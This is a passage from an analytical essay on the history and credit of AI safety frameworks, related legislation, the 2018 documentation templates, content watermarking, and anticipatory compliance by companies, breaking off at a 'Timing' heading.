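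The last step is to separate wording from substance, since companies and legislators use the same word for different things. Microsoft wrote that it uses "qualitative capability thresholds" because they allow flexibility. The EU Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so a company could probably satisfy SB 53 with language that falls short of the Code. Conversely, METR treats OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the same kind of policy despite their different names.

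### The order of events in 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw it. On 8 March, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) announced a plan to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if safety standards could be met. Neither company had written these standards yet.

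TIME reported on 13 September that Senator Scott Wiener was proposing SB 294, an "intent bill" that could not move through the legislature that year and served to gather comments. The press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* outlines a requirement for frontier developers to disclose which risks they test for, what they would do about warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities. Wiener's office described this as requiring AI labs to "practice responsible scaling".

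The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, a scale loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). The company committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety procedures fell behind the abilities of its models.

On 26 September 2023, ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, later renamed METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general account of such policies. The document lists five components of a good policy: limits on dangerous abilities, the protections needed to contain them, evaluation, a response when a model passes the limits, and accountability.

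ARC Evals published last, but the earlier documents give it much of the credit. The first version of Anthropic's policy describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic's accompanying announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own. Wiener's office had also consulted the Center on SB 294 and quoted Christiano in the press release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky recalled working with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, to develop and pitch the idea.

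Anthropic's acknowledgement is good evidence because the company gave away credit it could have kept, a week before ARC Evals published anything on the subject. METR's later statement that it introduced the concept in 2023 would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Anthropic's. Credit for the text of the policy is more mixed. Anthropic adapted the safety levels from a government scale, developed its tests for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) in consultation with ARC Evals, and acknowledged "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States.

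The full lineage, up to July 2026, is as follows.

| Date | Actor | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI | Call for public standards on when to stop training or withhold a model |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | Stated plan to bind its own development to such standards |
| 13 September 2023 | Senator Wiener, advised by the Alignment Research Center | Proposal to require disclosure of test plans and responses by law |
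| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, advised by ARC Evals | First policy in force at a company |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals | General template for any developer |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies at Seoul | Joint promise to publish frameworks |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice drafters | Framework as a way to meet a legal duty |
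| 29 September 2025 | California (SB 53) | Legal duty to publish a framework and comply with it |
| 19 December 2025 | New York (RAISE Act) | Second state law, amended in March 2026 to match California's |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois (SB 315) | Third state law, with compulsory audits |

### Where the record breaks

Private drafts cause the most trouble. A record built only from published documents would put ARC Evals fifth in 2023, behind two actors it had advised. Acknowledgements and footnotes correct some of these errors. METR's September post, for example, has a footnote pointing to earlier public discussions of responsible scaling by a California senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic. But Anthropic announced its plan in March, six months before ARC Evals published, and its staff may have thought of it themselves, or taken it from OpenAI's essay or from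 conversations with Christiano's team. Only letters, drafts or testimony could show which.

Unpublished practice makes adoptions look later than they were. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a safety framework, so a record of frameworks lists it as a non-adopter, whatever its staff do internally. A policy's date also does not show when the practices in it began. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its chatbot already used a separate model to detect harmful requests, and the company said it had previously committed to many of the measures at its then-current safety level.

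Web pages also change. ARC Evals published its post on 26 September 2023 and edited it on 26 October, after complaints from readers who worried that it seemed to offer companies' promises in place of laws. On the current page, the authors state that they did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future", but that sentence is in a paragraph rewritten in the October edit. Anyone who quoted it as the position of 26 September could misdate evidence of whether the originators wanted a law, which matters for credit. ARC Evals marked the change and linked to the original.

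Companies are often less helpful. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file at the same address, or under the same version label, with changed text and no new identifier. Three known versions could not be recovered. Zhu also traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions and concluded that 64 per cent of the material changes did not appear clearly in the company's own account of the revision. The figure drops to 30 per cent if a vague mention counts as disclosure. These percentages are rough, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, but they are large enough to justify checking changelogs against the texts themselves.

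### How far the norm life cycle fits companies

A list of dates does not explain why one company followed another. The best-known account of how such standards spread is the "norm life cycle" among states, which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998. In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals called norm entrepreneurs persuade some states to adopt a new standard of conduct. A tipping point comes when roughly a third of states have adopted it, including those without which the standard would be pointless. For a ban on landmines, those would include states that make them. In the second stage, a cascade, other states join with less persuasion, largely for legitimacy and reputation. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

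The first stage fits safety frameworks well. Christiano, Karnofsky and ARC Evals had a new standard, an organisation through which to promote it, and a plan. METR wrote in 2023 that it hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

The second stage fits less well. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, so a third of them would be about seven. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with policies by March 2025. Many of the nine newcomers may have been meeting a deadline rather than joining a cascade, because the Seoul signatories had promised governments that they would publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR still listed twelve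 in December 2025, and six signatories, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. In a cascade, pressure on the holdouts should grow, but these companies apparently felt little, perhaps because the best-known developers had already published and few people were watching the rest.

The dates also limit how much credit the Seoul summit can receive. Zhu says all twelve developers published their frameworks after the summit, but the first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came before it. The summit could therefore have led to at most nine of the twelve, though Google DeepMind's is a doubtful case because the company published it only days before the summit, knowing it was coming.

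Internalisation fits worst, because companies are still renegotiating the contents of their frameworks, even though publishing one has become routine for the leading developers. Anthropic, the first company to adopt a framework, published a version on 24 February 2026 that moved away from the commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, all the earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies, and that people should judge each revision on its merits. Zhu found that about three-quarters of the changes across the companies' revisions weakened or removed a commitment.

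Companies also differ from the states in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory because they are subject to governments. No higher authority can force the last states to comply with a norm, so compliance depends mostly on persuasion. When companies are adopting a norm, a legislature can step in partway through the cascade. California did so in September 2025, when eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the kind of framework they had promised.

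### What the legislators took over

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The dates fit this claim well for the two state laws but poorly for the EU Act. The EU enacted it in June 2024, two months before METR's first comparison of three companies' policies, and Anthropic had named EU proposals as an inspiration for its own policy in 2023. Company frameworks are a much more plausible foundation for the EU Code of Practice, which came a year after the Act.

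The most direct evidence on the Code comes from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (University of Oxford, July 2025). Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, mainly safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure in the safety and security section of the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

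This is good evidence that the drafters asked for little that the industry had not already discussed in public, but weaker evidence that companies were already doing what the Code requires. A relevant passage may be much less demanding than the measure it matches, five companies may be a minority of those examined, and Stelling and colleagues did not check practice or judge legal compliance. METR's count also rose from three frameworks to twelve while the drafters were writing the Code, so some of the "precedents" may have been written with the Code in mind. Comparing when companies acted, and under which laws, can test that possibility better than matching texts can.

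CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed in 2025. All nine share four duties: to have a safety framework, to publish at least part of it, to assess risks and to reduce them.

CSIS found that the bills that mirrored industry practice were the ones that became law, but it compared only six state bills. Governors signed three, Newsom vetoed one, and the other two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending. One of the three that passed, Illinois's, includes the compulsory audits that industry had fought elsewhere. CSIS also used Anthropic's proposal to represent industry frameworks because Anthropic wrote it to inform the debates on the state bills. A bill may therefore resemble the proposal because legislators followed common practice or because they followed one company's advice. Comparing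 the bills with companies' existing policies would be a cleaner test, and METR has done part of this by comparing the wording of those policies with that of SB 53 and the Code.

The state laws resemble each other partly because New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to align it with SB 53. They introduced the amendment in the month after Hochul signed the act. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid "Sacramento Effect". CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect" that also drew the Massachusetts bill towards it. The companies' influence on New York's law was therefore mostly indirect, through SB 53.

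SB 294 complicates the idea that law followed practice. Six days before any company had a framework in force, Senator Scott Wiener used the bill to propose a legal duty to disclose test plans. When he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, his office described its precautions as "in line with industry-leading best practices". In five months, the case for essentially the same duty had changed from one for starting something new to one for making every company do what the best already did. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies made that argument possible. Christiano had anticipated this in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which argued that voluntary action would not be enough and that company policies would make effective regulation easier.

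### What codification adds

The most obvious benefit of a law is that it can cover companies that never adopted the practice, but the state laws may extend coverage less than one would expect. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers above its computing and revenue thresholds. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI, and both companies already had frameworks. Epoch's list is probably incomplete, because Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists SB 53 among that company's legal requirements. Even so, the Seoul signatories without a framework are mostly smaller developers that are likely to fall below at least one threshold. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, and Epoch counted about fifteen more models between it and SB 53's.

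The law does affect laggards that have a framework but handle it carelessly. Zhu found that xAI had published no account of what changed in any of four successive revisions. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This is more than xAI had been publishing, but Zhu considers it the wrong remedy because a justification explains why a company changed its framework, and readers also need a list of what changed.

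Penalties are the simplest addition, since the Seoul commitments have none. Deadlines and reports to government are the biggest change in what companies must do. In California and Illinois, a developer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies. Under the EU Code, the limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. CSIS found incident reporting in most of the legislation it compared, but noted that it was not necessarily part of the Seoul commitments or Anthropic's proposal. Incident reporting seems to come from older laws. For example, rules on data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure also use a 72-hour limit.

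Several other elements also did not begin as part of companies' frameworks:

- California's protections for employees who report dangers follow a recommendation in the report by Newsom's expert group. New York's legislators had similar protections in their bill and took them out.
- Most of the bills make developers keep compliance records, generally for the life of the model plus five years. The EU Act requires ten years.
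- The EU Code covers risks to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which none of the American state bills include.
- SB 53 creates CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener had already proposed it in SB 294, building on a Stanford plan for a national research cloud.

Disclosure also became more public in the United States. Wiener's office pointed out that companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU Act, while SB 53 makes them post a more general version publicly.

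### Ratified choices or binding promises

One of two common descriptions of the state laws is that legislators ratified choices the industry had already made. The shared duties that CSIS found, the precedents that Stelling and colleagues collected, and Wiener's own word "codifies" all support this description. So does the text of SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe its own approach to thresholds and testing but leaves the content of that approach to the company. On this view, the legislature deserves credit for uniformity, and the companies and ARC Evals deserve credit for the safeguard.

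On the second reading, the companies had made promises they could withdraw at any time, and the law removed that option. People who hold this view consider a reversible promise only half a safeguard and credit the legislature with the other half. Anthropic made much the same argument for SB 53.

The February 2026 revision provides a test, because SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic moved away from its commitment to pause. Critics treated the change as a broken promise. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that withdrawing a promise does harm even when there is a strong reason for it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety. Both were arguing about reputation. It is unsurprising that the law did not prevent the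 change, because SB 53 binds a large developer to the framework it publishes under the statute, and Anthropic keeps that document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can also change the statutory framework if it publishes a justification in time.

The second reading is right about the form of the safeguard but mostly wrong about its content. A covered company can no longer quietly stop publishing a framework, or publish one and ignore it, without risking a penalty, but it can still replace a demanding promise with a weaker one. Anthropic's current policy lists the mitigations it plans to carry out itself in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and it explains the split by the limits of what a single developer can do. Legislators could turn those recommendations into duties for every developer, but none of the three state laws does so.

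Stopping rules show the difference between proposals and laws most clearly. OpenAI in February 2023, Anthropic in September and ARC Evals a week later all wrote about when a developer should stop, and eight of METR's twelve policies state conditions for halting development. New York's original bill would have required developers to hold back models that posed too high a risk, but negotiators removed the requirement, and CSIS lists it among the measures that found no consensus across the states. Credit for proposing a stopping rule belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC Evals. Legislators in the three states cannot claim credit for making it binding, and a company that still has such a rule can drop it.

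## Safeguards devised independently by several groups

OpenAI may have arrived at the idea of stopping rules independently of Anthropic and ARC Evals. Sociologists call such independent invention multiple discovery and have argued for a century about how common it is. The answer affects how much counterfactual credit a group earns by publishing first.

### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* puts the number at 148. They include calculus, the telephone (Bell and Gray) and the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Le Verrier). Ogburn explained this by arguing that inventions mostly recombine things that already exist. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

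According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Robert Merton argued in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only those made once need special explanation. Merton pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings were unknown when he died and were later rediscovered by other scientists.

Publication normally prevents such repeats. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that people capable of rediscovering something usually hear about it first and work on something else. This also makes Merton's claim hard to refute, since a discovery with one discoverer might have had more if the first had not published. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

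Lists of famous cases show that multiples happen, but not how often. The systematic counts Clancy gathered are much lower than Merton's claim might suggest. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, two or more teams had independently worked out about 2.9 per cent of proteins. If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will do so in twenty years. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else will publish the idea in twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas, "but not in the details".

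Critics of the early lists also complained that a loose enough definition makes different inventions look alike. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because its two claimants had contributed such different things, but they jointly credited Kant and Laplace with the nebular hypothesis, even though Laplace's account was more detailed. The legal scholar Mark Lemley revived the argument in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claiming that, of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. John Howells and Ron Katznelson wrote a critique. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that it examined only four of 33 inventions and agreed with his history of two of them. Howells and Katznelson answered on IPWatchdog (2011) that a court had upheld James Watt's steam engine patent despite an earlier patent cited against it,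 so the two inventions must have been different under the precise definitions of patent law.

Large citation databases have not settled what counts as the same discovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, count papers as multiples if later researchers cite them in place of the same earlier work. Their results support the broader claim that breakthroughs come in multiples, but a few ideas attract far more discoverers than Merton's model of random, independent events predicts. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. The two versions did the same job in one sense, but Turing's would have been more useful to an engineer who wanted to build a computer.

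### The documentation templates of 2018

In 2018, five groups proposed standard documents to accompany AI systems or the data used to train them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from suppliers' declarations that a product meets a standard. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

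| Template | Made public | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets | 23 March 2018 | Timnit Gebru and six others, mostly at Microsoft | Any dataset |
| Dataset nutrition label | May 2018 | Sarah Holland and four others, from a project with links to MIT and Harvard | Any dataset, in a short standard format |
| FactSheets | August 2018 | Thirteen IBM researchers | A finished AI service, which may combine several models |
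| Model cards | October 2018 | Margaret Mitchell and eight others, at Google and the University of Toronto | A trained model |
| Data statements | 2018, in a journal | Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, University of Washington | Language datasets |

Four tests help to decide whether such proposals were independent.

IBM's team wrote that FactSheets was "inspired by, and builds upon" work on documenting datasets and models. Mitchell and colleagues cited all four of the other templates and called model cards "complements" to datasheets. Citations can change between versions of a paper, however. The current text of FactSheets lists model cards among its inspirations, but also states that Mitchell's team proposed them after IBM first posted its paper. The IBM team must have revised the passage, so it doesn't show which work the paper credited in August 2018. The January 2020 text of *Datasheets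 for Datasets*, which cites all the others, may likewise differ from earlier versions.

The management scholar Bikard looks for "idea twins" with an algorithm that, as Clancy describes it, searches for papers that are repeatedly cited together in the same parenthesis. IBM's and Google's papers both cite the three dataset templates in one parenthesis, which suggests that both teams saw the templates as solving the same problem, but not that the inventors worked independently. Citation methods can also miss simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) warns that the kind of index Li and colleagues use can do so if one of the papers cites another, as these papers do.

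Microsoft's, Holland's and IBM's teams drew on different analogies (electronics datasheets, food labels and suppliers' declarations, respectively), so each probably had part of the idea already. Holland's team also had only weeks between Gebru's draft and its own paper, which is little time to develop a label from nothing. Google's analogies are less distinct, because Mitchell and colleagues say that warning labels on food and toys, and disclaimers in electronic datasheets, inspired their section on uses to avoid.

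Gebru co-wrote both the datasheets paper and, after moving from Microsoft to Google, the model cards paper, so model cards were not independent of datasheets. "Datasheets for Datasets" also thanks Bender and Mitchell for feedback, but does not say when they gave it. Shared funding is a weaker explanation for why several groups devised similar safeguards, since most of the authors worked for competing companies.

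Groups can invent a safeguard independently even if the same discovery prompted their work. Gebru's and Mitchell's teams both cited research by Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru, which found that commercial software for guessing people's gender from their faces was nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. If Buolamwini's discovery prompted the work of several groups, removing any one group would have mattered less than removing the discovery.

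On this evidence, the five templates were not all invented independently. The three dataset templates seem to have originated in parallel among people who were partly in touch. FactSheets combined IBM's own analogy with ideas from the dataset work, and model cards extended datasheets to models. Bender and Friedman's place in the order is uncertain because journal articles often spend months in review.

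### From templates to system cards

AI companies now publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and limits. In a footnote to its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI cites model cards, proposed in 2018, and earlier system cards as inspiration. Meta had already used the name in 2022 for its explanations of how products such as Instagram rank posts.

These reports keep several parts of the model card, including the developer's details, the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the evaluations and the known limitations. Mitchell and colleagues (2018) put most weight on results broken down by age, race, sex and combinations of these, while a frontier developer's system card usually gives more space to tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Other researchers developed those tests, so Mitchell and colleagues should get credit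 for only part of the system card.

A system card resembles IBM's FactSheets in scope. Arnold and colleagues argued that safe components can make an unsafe system, and that developers should therefore document the finished service. OpenAI's system card similarly covers the filters, usage policies and monitoring around GPT-4. The resemblance alone does not show that OpenAI took the idea from IBM, since anyone responsible for a chatbot would have reason to describe its filters.

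The other templates survived too. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) asks developers for a model card and a separate data card, and its advice on data cards is based on the Data Nutrition Project's guidelines. Model cards probably spread furthest because Hugging Face built a writing tool and a guidebook for them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on a model's downloads. Hugging Face can claim credit for making model cards routine among the many developers who share models there, though it did not invent them.

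### Marking AI-generated content

Methods for marking AI-generated content came from more varied groups, with different purposes and professions. Some wrote rules and others wrote software.

The earliest strand grew out of concern about deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. In November 2019, Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter, to let photographers attach a verifiable history to their pictures. In the same month, Chinese regulators issued rules that required conspicuous labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning. Neither seems likely to have copied the other, but both were worried about deepfakes.

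Adobe's project and a similar one backed by Microsoft, the BBC and others led in 2021 to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The two projects were not wholly separate, because The New York Times had taken part in both. C2PA's standard attaches a signed record to a file, showing who made it, what tool they used and how they edited it.

In 2011, Google researchers published a text watermark for machine translations so that Google could recognise its own output on the web. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, described a watermark for language models. Two months later, a University of Maryland team led by John Kirchenbauer published another. The team cited the 2011 work and Aaronson's announcement, but noted that the details of his scheme were not yet available. The two language-model watermarks were probably devised independently,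 with the 2011 work as a known precursor. Aaronson described his scheme two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release cannot have prompted it.

The Maryland method watermarks text by influencing a model's choice of each word. Software uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards green words. A detector that can reproduce the split counts the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green by chance. A passage of that length with 140 green words would be about 5.7 standard deviations above that, which is very strong evidence of a watermark.

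Google DeepMind launched SynthID, its own invisible watermark, for images in August 2023 and later extended it to text, audio and video. In the July 2023 White House pledge, companies including Google had promised to develop ways of telling users when content was AI-generated, such as watermarking. The five weeks between the pledge and the launch were too short to build such a system, so the work must have begun before the pledge, though the pledge may have hastened the launch.

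China was also early to make marking compulsory. Rules in force since January 2023 require providers of tools that synthesise content to add technical marks and, where the public might be misled, visible labels. More detailed measures, which have applied since 1 September 2025, distinguish "explicit" labels that people can see from "implicit" ones in a file's metadata. California's AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed in 2024, makes nearly the same distinction but calls the two kinds "manifest" and "latent" disclosures. Legislators later moved the start of its duties for AI providers to 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act sets the same date for its duty to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

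By the four tests, marking has a better claim to independent origins than the 2018 templates. The vocabularies differ even where the rules are similar, and few of the early authors worked together. Later efforts were less independent. Google and OpenAI both joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and California's law calls for hidden disclosures to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, so C2PA's members can claim some influence over how companies comply.

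### Credit when several groups are close

If the three dataset templates were parallel inventions, then without Gebru's team the first public proposal would have come in May 2018 instead of March. The date would have been the same without Holland's team or without Bender and Friedman. Gebru's team would therefore have had only a small effect on whether anyone proposed documenting datasets. It probably had a larger effect on what followed, because Google's model cards and IBM's FactSheets both drew on datasheets.

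By the same reasoning, people who work on neglected problems deserve more credit. Clancy suspects that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them. Biased face recognition had already alarmed several well-funded laboratories by 2018. But when a researcher devises a safeguard against a danger that nobody else takes seriously, it might otherwise not have been devised for many years.

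Even if somebody would have devised a safeguard anyway, the other groups were not necessarily redundant, as Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. A discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people work on it, and nobody knows how many is enough, because records of multiple discoveries omit those who tried and failed. If funders assume the result is certain and cut every team but one, they may never get it. Merton added that scientists often overlook a new idea the first time, so repeated announcements improve its chances of being noticed. Five templates in one year may have persuaded companies that documentation was becoming normal, even if one template would have been enough to explain the idea. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, later developed joint guidance based on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets.

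The strongest reply to this discounting of credit is that the inventors did not produce the same safeguard. Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two large technology companies. Teams were likely to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. A rival datasheet that covered the same topics in a different order might have drawn evasive answers.

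Methods of marking content also differ in ways that affect who should get credit. C2PA's signed record can carry a detailed history, but it is lost if a website strips the metadata or someone takes a screenshot. A watermark stays in the picture or text itself, but it carries less information, and paraphrasing can weaken a text watermark. Aaronson designed his scheme to leave the probability of each word unchanged on average, while the Maryland method changes those probabilities to make detection easier. A company that worries about the quality of its chatbot's writing might therefore accept Aaronson's scheme but refuse the Maryland method. Aaronson and the Maryland team should share credit for the idea of watermarking chatbot text, but each should get separate credit when a company uses their design.

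## Comparisons across companies and dates: acting ahead of regulation

People who design a safeguard need a company to use it, and companies sometimes do so because they expect a law. This is called anticipatory compliance, and it means that a law can be the reason for a safeguard introduced before it. For example, if a chatbot company starts checking ages in March, expecting a statute the following January, someone comparing only the dates might conclude that the company acted voluntarily and the legislature copied it, when the expected statute may have prompted the age checks.

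The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Some bill is nearly always pending somewhere, so an advocate can attribute almost any company's decision to fear of legislation. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs to know why threats of regulation work and have evidence that would look different if the company had another motive.

### How a law can work before it exists

Political scientists call the possibility that a government will step in if private actors fail to solve a problem the "shadow of hierarchy." In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) found that the threat of legislation made firms in two European industries willing to regulate themselves through voluntary environmental agreements. Once the agreements had prevented the legislation, public authorities had only weak control over how firms carried them out, and the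 two industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. On this account, legislators can claim much of the credit for an agreement but less for what firms then did under it.

Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, collected ten American case studies in which legislators changed the conduct of firms, professions or public bodies by threatening to legislate. A threat carries an implicit promise to drop the bill if the targets comply, so a successful threat produces no statute and won't appear in a count of laws. Threats can also be implicit, so there may be no speech or letter to find. In Halfteck's model, a threat's effect depends on whether firms believe it, which depends partly on legislators' reputations and prior commitments. Halfteck disapproved of the practice because it lets a legislator get a result without winning a majority or facing a veto or judicial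 review. If so, the credit for such a safeguard may belong to one committee chair rather than the legislature.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the economic version of the argument. In its model, citizens can get a law passed, but campaigning for it is costly. Firms can therefore adopt just enough of a safeguard that a campaign is no longer worthwhile, in which case the threat of a law produces the safeguard even though no law is passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 units to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily adopt a weaker safeguard worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody campaigns. The public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won the law, and the firms avoid the stricter rule. If a campaign cost only 2,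 the firms would have to offer slightly more than 8.

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether firms act ahead of regulation, with data on American releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as membership rose. This is good evidence that firms respond to organised citizens, but weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of a law in particular, because members of conservation groups can also boycott a company, sue it or complain to a newspaper.

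Firms cannot always prevent a law by acting voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments on American environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced all three groups' demand for stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. This fits what happened in California. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but gave as a reason for the law that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The companies with frameworks could not prevent legislation while others had none or had poor ones.

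*Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) examined European efforts to standardise the equipment that moves freight between ships, trains and lorries, and concluded that industry did not need a credible threat of legislation to regulate itself. The threat may even have done harm by turning a technical process into a political dispute. Threats of legislation therefore do not deserve credit for voluntary safeguards by default.

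### Other reasons to act early

Companies may adopt the same safeguard on the same day for different reasons. A company may fear lawsuits, or have business customers who will not buy a model without documentation. Its engineers may threaten to leave. Its founders may believe the danger is real, which is the reason companies usually prefer to give. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons also prevents bad publicity. A safeguard may even save money, as Lyon noted of pollution controls, since waste is often a sign of inefficiency.

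In Egorov and Harstad's (2017) model, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active, and to pre-empt regulation when one is. An observer who saw only the restraint could not tell which motive the firm had. The model also shows that self-regulation can cause delays, so a company's early adoption of a safeguard may deserve some blame as well as credit if it postpones a stronger rule.

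The wish to shape a rule is the motive hardest to distinguish from compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI were both complying with existing rules while trying to influence the next one. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) called for a federal law built around public frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protection, with an exemption for small developers. Anthropic already did most of this, or SB 53 already required it. OpenAI published its own compliance document on 28 May 2026, and within a week its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology described the proposal as "reverse federalism".

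But these motives should lead companies to act at different times. A company that wants to shape a law benefits from showing legislators a working practice before they settle the text. A company that only wants to comply can wait for the final text. One that wants to prevent the law altogether needs to act before the vote, and needs its competitors to do the same.

### Signs that separate the motives

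Five kinds of evidence help to tell an expected law from the other motives.

| Evidence | Suggests that the company expected a law | Suggests another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It acted when a bill became likely to pass, or just before the law took effect | It acted after a scandal, at a product launch, or with no serious bill pending |
| Wording | Its policy contains phrases that first appeared in the bill | It used the phrases before the bill, or took them from a shared template |
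| Geography | The safeguard applies only where the law does | The safeguard is the same everywhere |
| Coverage | Companies within the law's scope acted, and similar ones outside it did not | Both groups acted alike |
| Conduct after the threat recedes | It dropped the safeguard or stopped improving it | It carried on |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A company that keeps a safeguard after a bill fails may have built it only because of the bill, since maintaining a filter costs much less than building one. A company may also apply a safeguard worldwide because of one country's law, if running two versions of a product is more trouble than running one.

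### Timing

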